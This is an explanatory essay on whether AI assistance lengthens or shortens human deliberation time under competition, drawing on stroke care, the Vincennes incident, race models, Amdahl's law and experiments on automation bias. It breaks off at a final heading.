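# Whether AI assistance gives people more or less time to deliberate when they compete

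## What is deliberation time, and what sets how much of it people have?

Deliberation time is the time a person has to weigh a decision between learning what is at stake and the last moment when acting is useful. Artificial intelligence (AI) can lengthen or shorten it. Software gathers information, drafts options and carries out instructions much faster than people do, which should leave people more time to think. But people often compete, and a rival with the same software may use the time saved to act sooner, forcing everyone else to decide sooner too. This problem arises in financial trading, cyber defence, military planning and nuclear crises, and among the companies that build AI.

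Emergency medicine is a simpler case, since every step is urgent but there is no opponent. In some severe strokes, a clot blocks a large artery in the brain. A specialist can remove it with a catheter, but this procedure, called thrombectomy, helps less the later it starts. In *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023) followed 243 such patients at four Houston hospitals. The hospitals switched on detection software at different dates, in an order the researchers chose largely at random.

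In a typical case without the software, the first head scan began about 15 minutes after the patient arrived, and patients who could have a clot-dissolving drug received it at around minute 30. Meanwhile, somebody had to notice that this scan, among many others, might show a blocked artery, and then reach everyone who prepares and performs the procedure. Thrombectomy began at minute 100. The software analysed the scan in under five minutes on average and sent an alert to the phones of the whole team, who could check the images and talk to each other in the same application, but doctors still made the decisions. With the software, thrombectomy began at minute 88, and the saving was 11.2 minutes after adjustment for age, sex and severity. The teams used that time to start the procedure earlier, which is probably the best use of it for a stroke patient.

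Speeding up one step shortens the whole process only if the later steps were waiting for it. *Impact of an automated large vessel occlusion detection tool on clinical workflow* compared 439 suspected strokes before a hospital adopted such a tool with 321 afterwards. Radiologists' reports took 22 minutes on average, down from about 31, but the time from hospital arrival to treatment did not change.

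### The basic sum

What the stroke team goes through is a decision cycle: the full sequence of noticing, interpreting, choosing and acting. The decision window is the time from an event to the last moment at which a response is still useful. The whole cycle has to fit inside the window, which gives a simple sum:

**deliberation time = decision window − time to gather and interpret − time to act**

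Suppose the window is 60 minutes. A staff needs 40 minutes to collect the facts and make sense of them, and 10 to carry out whatever its chief decides. That leaves the chief 10 minutes to deliberate. If AI cuts preparation and execution to 5 minutes each, the chief has 50 minutes, five times as long, under the same deadline. Further speedups can add at most 10 minutes, because that is all the other work left to cut.

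Deliberation time can also be negative. If the unassisted staff have only 45 minutes, they run out of time before anyone has made a choice. They must then act on incomplete information or follow a rule they wrote beforehand.

The sum treats preparation as time in which nobody deliberates, which is often wrong. Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development*, point out that programmers who write code by hand reflect while they write it. When AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks largely on their own) write the code, it appears quickly, and reflection becomes a separate step that still takes human time. By the same reasoning, some of the staff's 40 minutes were already thinking time. A chief who receives a finished summary at minute 5 has more minutes left, but may know the material less well than someone who spent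 40 minutes putting it together. Reichel and colleagues base their argument on a review of 20 sources about slow software development and have not yet tested it on developers at work. Still, it is a good reason not to treat the 50 minutes as five times as much thought.

### Three meanings of "more time"

People who say AI gives them more time may mean more minutes before a deadline, which the sum measures. They may also mean more human attention for each decision, or more calendar time per unit of change in the world. One of these can increase while another decreases.

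The time that passes before a decision can be much longer than the time the decision-maker has to think about it. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard, after its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), 7 minutes and 5 seconds passed between the first detection of the aircraft and the decision to fire. The captain learned of a possible threat 3 minutes and 40 seconds before that decision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The crew had already spent about three minutes noticing, identifying and reporting the aircraft. The general who reviewed the case estimated that the captain actually had less than one minute to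 decide, as the aircraft came within ten miles.

For most of that time the captain was focused on his ship's fight with small Iranian boats. One of its guns had jammed, and his display stayed on the boats, so he relied on an officer beside him for the air picture. That officer passed on reports, by then shouted, that the aircraft was diving towards the ship. The officer's own console would have shown him that it was climbing, and he still had the few seconds he needed to check it.

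The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a computerised radar and weapons system that normally gives a crew more time to decide because it detects aircraft far away. But Flight 655 had taken off from a nearby airfield, so the system could not have detected it earlier. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that Aegis "could not lengthen the Captain's decision time".

People can also run short of attention when no deadline is near. An overseer, meaning a person responsible for approving, correcting or stopping what a system does, who has eight hours a day to review 12 applications can spend 40 minutes on each. If AI then prepares files so quickly that 96 arrive each day, and nobody hires more overseers, each application gets five minutes, even if its deadline is a week away. The review load, the number of items that need human judgement in a given period, has grown eightfold.

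Calendar time per unit of change matters most for institutions. If a legislature needs two years to pass a law on some technology, and a substantially new version appears every two years, the law is one version behind when it takes effect. If a new version appears every six months, the law is four versions behind, even if AI has given every legislator better briefings and more free time to read them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) raises this possibility for AI itself, since companies could spend the time they gain on advancing capabilities, and faster progress would then demand more oversight.

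### Who chooses, and where the deadline comes from

In AI assistance, a machine does part of the decision cycle, but a person still chooses. Under delegation, the machine chooses within limits that a person set beforehand. People still deliberate under delegation, but they do it earlier, when setting the limits, and may have weeks to do so.

In practice, assistance can become delegation without anyone deciding that it should. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an essay from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), imagines an intelligence officer on a destroyer whose screen shows a recommended target with a confidence score of 94 percent. She has time to read the score, but not to ask what explains the other 6 percent or whether the radio signal really belongs to the vessel in the picture, and she approves the target. This is assistance on paper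 because a person made the choice, but by the sum above her deliberation time was close to zero.

ARI proposes a minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack, which commanders could waive when they had to. The number comes mainly from studies of drivers who take back control from automated cars. With less than about three seconds, drivers cannot form even a minimal picture of the situation. Their understanding improves up to about seven seconds, and after that the gains shrink. But judging a target is much harder than taking back a steering wheel. ARI also cites a Patriot missile operator in Iraq who had just under ten seconds and could not prevent the shooting down of an allied Tornado jet. Five seconds seems long enough to take in a recommendation but not to question it.

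The same erosion can happen over days. Reichel and colleagues describe an agent that picks a software component, then builds further parts and tests on top of it before any developer looks. The developer can still object, but objecting is now harder because later work depends on the component. Even a long, careful review may come after the decision window has closed.

Whether people keep the time that faster software saves them depends largely on who or what sets the deadline. Some deadlines are physical and others come from rules, and faster software alone changes neither kind. Physical deadlines include how quickly brain tissue dies and how soon an incoming rocket arrives. ARI exempts systems that intercept projectiles in flight because physics fixes how long they have to act. Rules set other deadlines. American hospitals earn certification as stroke centres partly on the time from arrival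 to treatment, and the bodies that wrote that standard could change it.

Some deadlines exist because a rival may act first. The pressure they create depends on the speed premium, which is what a competitor gains by acting before its rivals. Under symmetric adoption, where all competitors use comparable tools, the time available before such a deadline may shrink. Ordinary office work already has a mild version of this pressure. One participant interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI, said, "If we do not use AI tools, we will be behind."

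Such deadlines also depend on what people believe about their rivals. The captain of the *Vincennes* thought he had to fire before an attacking fighter came within missile range, but there was no fighter, so he did not actually face that deadline.

### What the time is for

Several safeguards against bad decisions take time, and the *Vincennes* record includes examples of most of them. People can check the evidence, as the officer could have done on his console. They can consult each other; one officer did suggest that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody pursued the suggestion. They can also notice that a signal hasn't repeated, which may reveal a false alarm, but only if they keep watching. The F-14 identification rested on a transponder code that the ship picked up once, early in the flight, and never again. Finally, people need time to change their minds after forming a view,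 which is hard when forming it has taken all the available time.

More time does not guarantee a better decision. The captain had permission to fire at 20 miles but chose to wait, because the ship had detected none of the electronic emissions he would have expected from a fighter. At the aircraft's speed, waiting gave him about two minutes. Some 20 to 30 seconds before he decided, he received a false report that the aircraft was diving, which left him with worse information than he had before the wait. Among the reviewers, the general thought the report may have been pivotal, while the chairman of the Joint Chiefs doubted that one report would have settled the matter.

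People may also not use the time they have. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* checked AI output less when they were in a hurry, but also when the stakes seemed low or the task bored them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can persist even when people have plenty of time. People also lose skills they don't practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) restates an old observation about automation, that the more capable the system is, the harder it is for a person to step in reliably, because routine automation leaves people least prepared for the rare cases that need them.

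### Wiener's warning and Boyd's loop

The worry that people are too slow to control fast machines is older than modern AI. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised it in a lecture in December 1959. In the published version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he warned that because people are slow, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified". He gave the example of a driver who reacts to danger only after the car has hit the wall. He allowed that people might sooner or later understand anything a machine does, but they might do so only after the machine had finished, when criticism would be too late to matter.

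Wiener argued that an off switch does not solve this, because a person must also know in time when to use it. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He concluded that when a machine is too fast to interrupt, people had better be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. In present terms, people who delegate to such a machine must deliberate first. Wiener also saw trouble in the opposite case, where a person takes part in something much slower than a human life, such as the development of science. He thought it naive to assume that rushing to use new powers there is always for the better.

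Wiener was mostly concerned with a person and a machine working together, whereas John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter instructor, focused on the opponent. In briefings from 1976 to 1996, Boyd described conflict as a contest between decision cycles. Each cycle, known as an "OODA loop", consists of observation, orientation, decision and action. In the first briefing, he wrote, "He who can handle the quickest rate of change survives." *The Essence of Strategy* (Richards, 2017) traces the idea of competing decision cycles to a similarity Boyd saw between fighter combat, Israel's 1976 raid on Entebbe and the German blitzkrieg of 1940.

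Boyd meant more by this than being faster, which is how many readers take it. Slightly East of New's *An agile interlude* (2012), a blog post on his work, notes that he recommended a faster tempo "or, better yet" getting inside the adversary's loop, and so treated the two as different. Getting inside the loop means repeatedly changing the situation before the other side has understood it, using deception as well as speed. In the basic sum, quick moves shorten the opponent's window, and confusion lengthens the time the opponent needs to interpret events.

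Boyd's loop now underpins the US military's plans for linking its sensors and forces across all the services, according to *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*. The aim is to "turn inside" the opponent's decision cycle, so that the opponent must keep going back to observe and orient. A commander who follows this doctrine tries to take deliberation time away from the opponent, and must assume that the opponent is trying to do the same.

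## When does faster work leave more time to think, and when does a rival take it away?

Boyd's commander wants to act before the opponent and to be right, but a minute of thought that helps the commander be right also delays the action. Economists study this problem as a preemption game, in which each player would like to wait and learn more but loses something if another player moves first. *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (2015) analyses such a game between two firms deciding when to invest. In some phases both firms would gain from leading, and if one hesitates, the other becomes the leader. The economist Thomas Schelling reasoned similarly about surprise attack.

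In *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022), a player without a rival gathers information until she is confident enough, then acts. A rival who knew this plan could act a moment earlier, so competing players choose when to stop partly at random. When information is easy to gather and the players are fairly optimistic from the start, they gather less of it than they would alone and more often take the risky action immediately.

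### A race between two sides

How much of the time that AI saves goes to thinking in such a contest? The race below is an illustration with invented numbers, simple enough to solve by hand. Two sides learn of the same opportunity at the same moment. On each side, machines do their part of the work, a person deliberates for D minutes, and the side then acts. Finishing times vary somewhat, so a head start improves the odds of being first but may not guarantee it:

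**chance of being first = 1/2 + (rival's expected finishing time − own expected finishing time) ÷ 2s**

Here s is the timing uncertainty, in minutes. Two sides that expect to finish together each have a 50% chance of finishing first, and a side that is s minutes ahead is certain to be first. If s is 20, each minute of delay lowers a side's chance of finishing first by 2.5 percentage points.

Being first is worth V, which is the speed premium. Against this, a person who has thought for only D minutes may still make a mistake:

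**expected cost of error = L × exp(−D/c)**

L is the expected loss from deciding without any thought, and c measures how slowly judgement improves. Every c minutes of deliberation remove about 63% of the remaining expected loss. If L is 100 and c is 10 minutes, the expected loss falls to 37 after ten minutes and to 14 after twenty.

Each side wants the largest possible value of V times its chance of being first, minus its expected cost of error. An extra minute of thought lowers the chance of being first by 1/2s, which costs V/2s. It also reduces the expected cost of error by about (L/c) × exp(−D/c). This benefit is large at first and shrinks as the person goes on thinking. The best time to stop is when the benefit of another minute has fallen to its cost. Setting the two equal and solving for D gives:

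**D = c × ln(2sL ÷ cV)**

where ln is the natural logarithm. With c = 10 minutes, s = 20 minutes, L = 100 and V = 10, D is 10 × ln 40, or 36.9 minutes.

The machines' processing time does not appear in this formula. It affects who is likely to finish first, but not what a person stands to lose by thinking for another minute. Suppose AI cuts the machine work on both sides from 20 minutes to 5. The whole cycle shrinks from 56.9 minutes to 41.9, and each person still deliberates for 36.9. Under a fixed deadline, each person could have spent all 15 minutes saved on thinking, and the expected loss from error would have fallen from 2.5 to about 0.6.

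When only one side saves time, it does not use that time to think either. If its machines become 8 minutes faster, its chance of being first rises to 70%. Thinking for 8 more minutes would return it to even odds and reduce its expected loss from error by only 1.4, while the better odds are worth 2.

| Change from the starting case | Deliberation time (minutes) | Expected cost of error |
|---|---|---|
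| None | 36.9 | 2.5 |
| Both sides' machines save the same time | 36.9 | 2.5 |
| One side's machines save 8 minutes | 36.9 on both sides | 2.5 on both sides |
| Being first is worth ten times as much (V = 100) | 13.9 | 25 |
| Judgement improves twice as fast (c = 5) | 21.9 | 1.25 |
| Finishing times are more predictable (s = 12) | 31.8 | 4.2 |

In this model, symmetric adoption alone leaves thinking time unchanged. But AI might shorten deliberation indirectly by raising the speed premium, for instance by letting the winner exploit a lead more fully. It might also do so by making finishing times more predictable, because machines now do the steps that used to vary most.

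Shorter deliberation can also accompany better decisions. A very clear briefing might halve c, which would cut deliberation by 15 minutes but also halve the expected loss from error. Someone who measured only deliberation time would count this as a change for the worse.

The formula holds only if s is greater than c. Otherwise a side would do better to give up on being first and think for as long as it liked. The same is true of a side whose machines are too far behind, which with the starting numbers means more than 10 minutes. Once V reaches 400, the best deliberation time is zero.

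### Evidence from scientific races

Scientists face a version of this race, since the first to publish a finding gets most of the credit. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) models two scientists who work on the same project in secret and decide how long to let it mature. Neither knows when the other started, but each believes her rival's starting time is equally likely to fall anywhere in a fixed interval around her own. The scientists publish sooner, with lower-quality work, when the winner's share of the credit is larger or the interval is narrower, which matches the effects of V and s above. They also rush more when a rival is more likely to exist at all. The simple race leaves this effect out because it always has two sides.

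In Hill and Stein's model, researchers rush important projects most because those projects attract more rivals. Importance alone would not shorten the work, since it raises the value of a careful result as much as the value of being first. The same is true in the simple race, where multiplying both V and L by ten leaves D unchanged.

Hill and Stein tested their model on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins. They could use it to compare quality because it scores how well each structure fits the experimental data, regardless of the protein's importance. They predicted each protein's importance from what researchers knew before starting work on it, then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with those at the 10th. Scientists finished the more important structures over two months sooner, but the quality was about 0.7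 standard deviations lower.

The pattern was weaker among publicly funded groups whose mission was to deposit many structures and who cared less about publishing first, so the difficulty of working on important proteins is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in several fields, randomly varying how competitive a project seemed. Researchers who believed they had strong competition worked faster and did fewer quality checks. Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality in the protein archive, but they usually had to run a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that those improvements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

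A laboratory game tests more directly whether the effort of gathering information matters. In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019), 260 students guessed which of two colours was more common on grids of 25 hidden tiles, which they could uncover one by one before guessing. Some students earned money for every correct guess. Others earned nothing for a grid if a previous player had guessed it correctly in less time. Competition led students to uncover 3.7 fewer tiles per grid and lowered their accuracy by 7 percentage points.

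In another version, students had to solve an arithmetic problem before revealing each tile, which added about 3.6 seconds. Under competition, they revealed 3.1 fewer tiles and their accuracy again fell by 7 points. Tiokhin and Derex found no evidence that the slower process changed the effect of competition, although their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a difference. This fits the idea that faster processing does not by itself protect careful work. But the students played against recordings of people who had faced no competition, so the experiment did not test what happens when both sides keep adjusting to each other.

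Competition also reduced search in other experiments and simulations. *Rivals in the dark* (Phillips, Hertwig and colleagues, 2014) found that people searched drastically less when a rival could take the better option first. In the evolutionary simulation in *The Janus face of Darwinian competition*, agents under the most extreme competition took only one sample before choosing.

### Where other models disagree

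Phillips and colleagues' results on timing uncertainty seem to contradict the simple race. In their simulations, minimal search is the best policy for someone who doesn't know how long rivals will search, whereas in the race, more timing uncertainty (a larger s) gives people more time. The two kinds of uncertainty probably differ. In the race, each side knows roughly when its rival will finish, but not the exact minute. Someone who has no idea of the rival's plan must also allow for a rival who chooses immediately.

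Published work also suggests that a side with faster tools may spend some of its lead on thought. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models researchers who have breakthroughs in private and choose how long to develop them before disclosure. When abilities differ in the model, the more efficient researcher always lets an idea mature longer than the less efficient opponent does. In the simple race, the faster side spends none of its lead on thought, partly because it loses the same 2.5 points for each minute of delay however far ahead it is. With a more realistic bell-shaped uncertainty, a side that was well ahead would lose less per minute and would keep some of its lead for deliberation.

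A rival's failure to invest can be a reason to wait. In Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti's *Negative Results in Science*, two players receive separate signals about the same risky project. A player who could invest first has to consider that the other may have held back because of bad news. When signals are more likely to be private, players therefore gather more evidence and invest later. Competition still leaves them with no expected profit from investing.

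Reputation can also slow people down. Pant and Trombetta (2025), in *The newsroom dilemma*, model two news outlets that fear losing a story to each other. Readers can compare when the two outlets published, which tells them more about each one's reliability than they could learn from one outlet alone. This gives the outlets more reason to be accurate, which can outweigh the pressure to publish early. In terms of the race, reputation raises L. Reputation can slow people down only where somebody later finds out who was careless and can penalize them.

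The error curve in the race rests on the assumption that a person makes fewer errors when given more time on the same problem. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, compared professional chess players' moves with those of a chess engine and found that faster decisions were better on average. This does not mean that the players would have improved by thinking less. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015) explains that people who choose when to stop may stop early because the answer is already clear, so quick decisions can be more accurate. If an experimenter interrupts them at arbitrary moments instead, extra time should improve accuracy. An easy problem has a small c, and it may need very little deliberation even when nobody is competing.

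### The cost of keeping a person in the process

Each side in a race has one chance to act, but many competitors repeat the same process all year. A software company, for example, cares how many improvements it completes as well as when it finishes each one. In this kind of competition, the important measure is how much a human step slows the whole cycle.

In a second example, again with invented numbers, a process takes 100 hours. A person spends 10 hours on review, during which the machines are idle, and AI can speed up the other 90.

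| Other work per cycle (hours) | Cycles a year with review | Cycles a year without review | Speedup from removing review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 88 | 97 | 1.11 times |
| 9 | 461 | 973 | 2.1 times |
| 0.9 | 804 | 9,733 | 12 times |

At first, a competitor that drops the review gains 11% in speed, which may not be worth the extra mistakes. Once the other work takes less than an hour, dropping the same review makes the process twelve times as fast, because almost all of the cycle is now spent waiting for the reviewer, who is no slower or less useful than before.

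The underlying arithmetic is Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967 and originally concerned computers with many processors. If a fraction p of a job can run in parallel on N processors, the whole job speeds up by:

**speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/N)**

The speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), however large N becomes. If review takes 10 of every 100 hours, p is 0.9 and the work can go at most ten times faster. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the law to people who work with AI agents. It replaces the part of a program that must run in sequence with the share of decisions that need human judgement because the agent cannot predict what the person wants.

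*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) argues that each further step a company hands to AI brings a greater speedup than the one before, so holding back becomes a growing disadvantage against competitors. It cites a report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, that around 80% of the time in working sessions with Claude is spent waiting for human input. If those waits were eliminated and nothing else changed, the sessions would run five times as fast.

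But the temptation to skip review depends on how people compete. Review takes 10 hours in every row of the table, so in a single race for a single prize, skipping it would give the same 10-hour head start however fast the machines were. Faster machines increase the incentive only where competitors gain from completing more cycles, or where each cycle helps them with the next.

The calculation also leaves out the mistakes that review prevents. If unreviewed work needed an average of 12 extra hours of repair per cycle, removing the 10-hour review would lengthen each cycle by two hours, however fast the machines were. This reason to keep the review weakens if AI also speeds up repairs, and it doesn't apply to harm that falls on somebody else.

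A company can sometimes keep the reviewer and avoid most of the wait. The machines can keep working during the review, as long as the company can undo their work if the reviewer objects. Tests and formal proofs can also do part of the checking. But when a person objects late, other work already depends on the choice, which is the problem Reichel and colleagues described.

### Review load

Liang also mentions Gustafson's law, a counterpoint to Amdahl's law. People with more computing power often take on a bigger job instead of finishing the old one sooner. If they do this with AI, they have more to review even when no rival shortens a deadline.

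In an invented example, an overseer makes 16 decisions in an eight-hour day, so each gets 30 minutes. AI then raises output tenfold, to 160 items a day, but also screens out 80% of them as not needing a person. That still leaves 32 decisions, so the overseer has 15 minutes for each, half as much time as before.

The break-even point is 90%, where 16 items again reach the overseer. In general, if output grows k times, AI must screen out a share of:

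**1 − 1/k**

just to keep the time per decision the same. A hundredfold increase requires 99%. As of mid-2026, Anthropic's engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according to Fortune (2026), which would put the break-even at 87.5%. Above that point people do gain time. If AI had screened out 95% of the 160 items, the overseer would have had eight decisions left and a full hour for each.

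Even at break-even, the average can be misleading, because screening usually removes the easy cases and leaves people with the harder ones. Suppose that 2 of the original 16 decisions were hard and took two hours each, while the other 14 took about 17 minutes each. With ten times the output, there are 20 hard decisions and 140 easy ones. If AI correctly handles every easy one, people have 24 minutes for each hard one, a fifth of the time they had before. Nobody spends any time on cases that the screening wrongly removes.

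An overseer can refuse to hurry, but then the unreviewed items pile up. Pistillo and colleagues give an example of an incident where monitoring software flags 5,000 actions by AI agents, while staff can review about 50 a week. Reviewing them all would take almost two years, so although every case might get careful attention, most reviews would come much too late to stop anything.

Liang assumes that people must specify, check and correct a roughly constant share of the work, so twice the output needs about twice the human effort. Better agents lower the share, but the effort still grows in proportion to output unless the agent can do the job alone. Liang calls this result little more than bookkeeping, since it follows directly from the assumptions. It would fail if agents learned what a person wanted during the task, because they would then need fewer instructions. Machine-checkable standards,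 such as tests and proofs, can also remove most of the human checking.

Higher reliability can also greatly reduce the load. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 100 steps without error only 37% of the time. An overseer who wants at least an 80% chance that the work between checks is free of errors would have to check every 22 steps. At 99.9% reliability per step, the overseer would have to check only every 223 steps. So if errors fall tenfold while output rises tenfold, the overseer has about as much time as before.

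*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that when general-purpose AI takes over the analysis itself, meaningful oversight requires the time, attention and expertise that the AI was supposed to free. This seems right when a person can check the work only by redoing most of it. It is too pessimistic when checking is much quicker than doing the work, or when good screening leaves only a few cases to check. Still, the volume of work may be a problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) predicts that AI output could overwhelm human overseers long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand.

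### Conditions for gaining and losing time

According to these models, people can gain time to think when:

- physics or a rule sets the deadline;
- AI screens out enough items to more than offset the growth in output;
- reviewers can work while the machines continue, and can still reverse what the machines have done.

People tend to lose time when:

- the speed premium rises relative to the cost of a mistake;
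- rivals' finishing times become easier to predict, or more rivals enter;
- competitors gain from completing more cycles, and human steps take up most of each cycle;
- output grows faster than screening can offset.

If two rivals adopt equally fast tools and none of these things changes, each side should have about as much time to deliberate as before, because the time saved shortens the cycle.

### Beliefs, repetition and agreements

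The simple race assumes that both sides know what being first is worth, but real competitors often misjudge it. Hill asked scientists what share of its citations a project would lose if a rival published first. They guessed 59%, but the real penalty was nearly three times smaller, according to Kellogg Insight (2025), a magazine of Northwestern University's business school. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams who lost such races were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish. In the simple race, if V is really 10 but both sides believe it is 30, they deliberate for 25.9 minutes instead of 36.9, and the expected loss from error triples to 7.5. Better information about the prize would restore those 11 minutes without any new technology.

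Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two firms whose research risks a shared disaster. In the model, if neither firm is confident enough that the other is rational, neither ever stops its research.

Repeated contact can give competitors a reason not to rush, because if one does, the other can rush in return and both lose future cooperation. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, the threat of racing later can keep firms from racing now. This is harder when progress is hidden, because a firm that starts racing can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

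Both sides of the simple race would gain from a binding agreement to think for longer. If each person took 10 more minutes, the odds would stay even and the expected loss from error would fall from 2.5 to 0.9. But a side that took the extra time alone would lose 2.5 by being less likely to finish first and gain only 1.6 from better judgement, so each side has a reason to wait only if the other is bound to wait too. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) finds the same structure in a model of financial markets. All the traders would be better off if they could commit not to invest in speed, but each one gains by investing.

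An agreement between rivals would not remove every reason for haste. *Competition and Errors in Breaking News* (Shahanaghi, 2022) models news firms that sometimes report a story without evidence. Competition contributes to the resulting errors, but a firm that cannot commit to waiting for evidence may make them even without a competitor.

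## Do people spend the time that AI saves them on thinking?

People with plenty of time and no rival may still settle for the first decent answer, and AI can supply one in seconds. The simple race leaves this out, because people in it use spare minutes to keep thinking until the risk of losing outweighs the benefit of further thought.

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) tested whether people who start with AI benefit from extra time. They asked 393 people in the United States to imagine sitting on the council of a city with contaminated water. The company responsible offered to address the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had to decide whether to accept the offer and write an essay defending their choice, using seven documents that varied in relevance and reliability.

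About half of the participants had 10 minutes for the task, and the rest had 30. In a pilot without a time limit, people took about 20 minutes. The researchers also varied when participants could use a chatbot that had all the documents. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer models have long since surpassed. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each assessment of a document's trustworthiness, and lost points for invented claims, repetition and writing errors.

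| When the chatbot was available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Gain from extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

Twenty extra minutes raised scores by three or four points for people who began on their own, but by only about one point for people who began with the chatbot. Everyone had to stay on the task until the time ran out, so leaving early can't explain the difference. Compared with the 10-minute groups, people who began with the chatbot and had 30 minutes added almost no arguments beyond those it had given them, while people who began alone added about two. Given 30 minutes, people with constant access to the chatbot could later recall the main points of about two documents, compared with three for people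 who never had it.

The differences between the four 30-minute scores could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the value of extra time depended on when people could use the chatbot. The study also tested only one task, and its online participants had no real stake in the city's water. Still, participants rated their own critical thinking about the same in every group, which suggests that people who think less because of AI may not notice.

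### Advice under time pressure

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) examines how people use AI advice when they are hurried. In the main experiment, 316 people spent 20 minutes prescribing medicines to imaginary aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and rules linking symptoms to medicines, so each case was a logic puzzle with a best answer and an acceptable one.

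Some participants saw the AI's recommendation, with a short reason, alongside the puzzle. Others saw it only after giving their own answer, which they could then change. A third group got a random mix of formats, and a smaller group had no AI. The researchers set the AI to recommend the best medicine 60% of the time, the acceptable one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Half the participants also saw two timers, one for the session and one that suggested 60 seconds per puzzle but did not enforce it.

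| AI recommendation | Timers | Seconds per puzzle | Score out of 100 | Flawed advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 86 | 66 | – |
| None | Yes | 44 | 51 | – |
| Shown with the puzzle | No | 76 | 77 | 41% |
| Shown with the puzzle | Yes | 41 | 74 | 59% |
| Shown after a first answer | No | 79 | 79 | 36% |
| Shown after a first answer | Yes | 55 | 76 | 44% |

Automation bias was stronger under time pressure. When people saw the AI's recommendations straight away, those with timers accepted 59% of the flawed ones, compared with 41% for those without timers. But people with timers still scored much higher with the AI than without it, 74 compared with 51, because most of its advice was good.

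The researchers set the AI's error rate themselves, so these results don't depend on how good the models of the time were. A current system would probably solve nearly all of these puzzles, so copying its answers would do little harm. Copying would do more harm on problems where current systems still fail.

An earlier experiment by the same team suggests that people can keep rushing after time pressure ends. The 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers, and once they had worked with a timer, they kept much the same pace without one. They may have become better at the puzzles, but Swaroop and colleagues think they had learned to work quickly and kept doing so even where it made them less accurate. Participants in this experiment accepted more flawed advice under time pressure, but the increase was too small to rule out chance.

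In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) gave people tasks that involved spatial reasoning and estimating counts. People answered alone, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. Those who had longer for the final answer seem to have been more likely to follow the AI.

Most of the difference probably comes from whether people answered before seeing the AI's recommendation. The participants in Cao's study already had an answer and tended to stick to it, so they needed time to be persuaded. Those who saw the AI's recommendation first in Swaroop's study needed time to find a reason to reject it. In both cases, hurried people tended to keep the answer they had first. The order doesn't explain everything, because people in Swaroop's study who answered first also accepted flawed advice slightly more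 often under time pressure. Following AI more often is not necessarily a mistake, since people who have time to weigh good advice should often take it.

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Salatino, Prével and colleagues asked 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels to act as drone operators. Participants had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack a group of enemies, sometimes with an AI recommendation. The researchers report no effect of time pressure or AI on how often participants attacked, though they had expected time pressure to make participants rely more on the AI and change their decisions. Participants attacked in 96% of the cases where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of those where it was clearly wrong and 60% of the morally difficult ones.

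Their sense of responsibility did change a little. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated it at 69 with the AI and 75 without it, and at 71 with 4 seconds and 73 with 15. People who feel less responsible might check less carefully, but the experiment did not measure how often participants accepted bad advice. With only 36 participants, it could also have missed a moderate effect on their decisions. An experiment by Tatasciore and Loft (2024), which Salatino and colleagues cite, gives more direct evidence of automation bias. Participants who used automated advice to assign unmanned vehicles to missions detected fewer of the system's errors when they had 12 seconds per decision than when they had 25.

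### What happens after the advice

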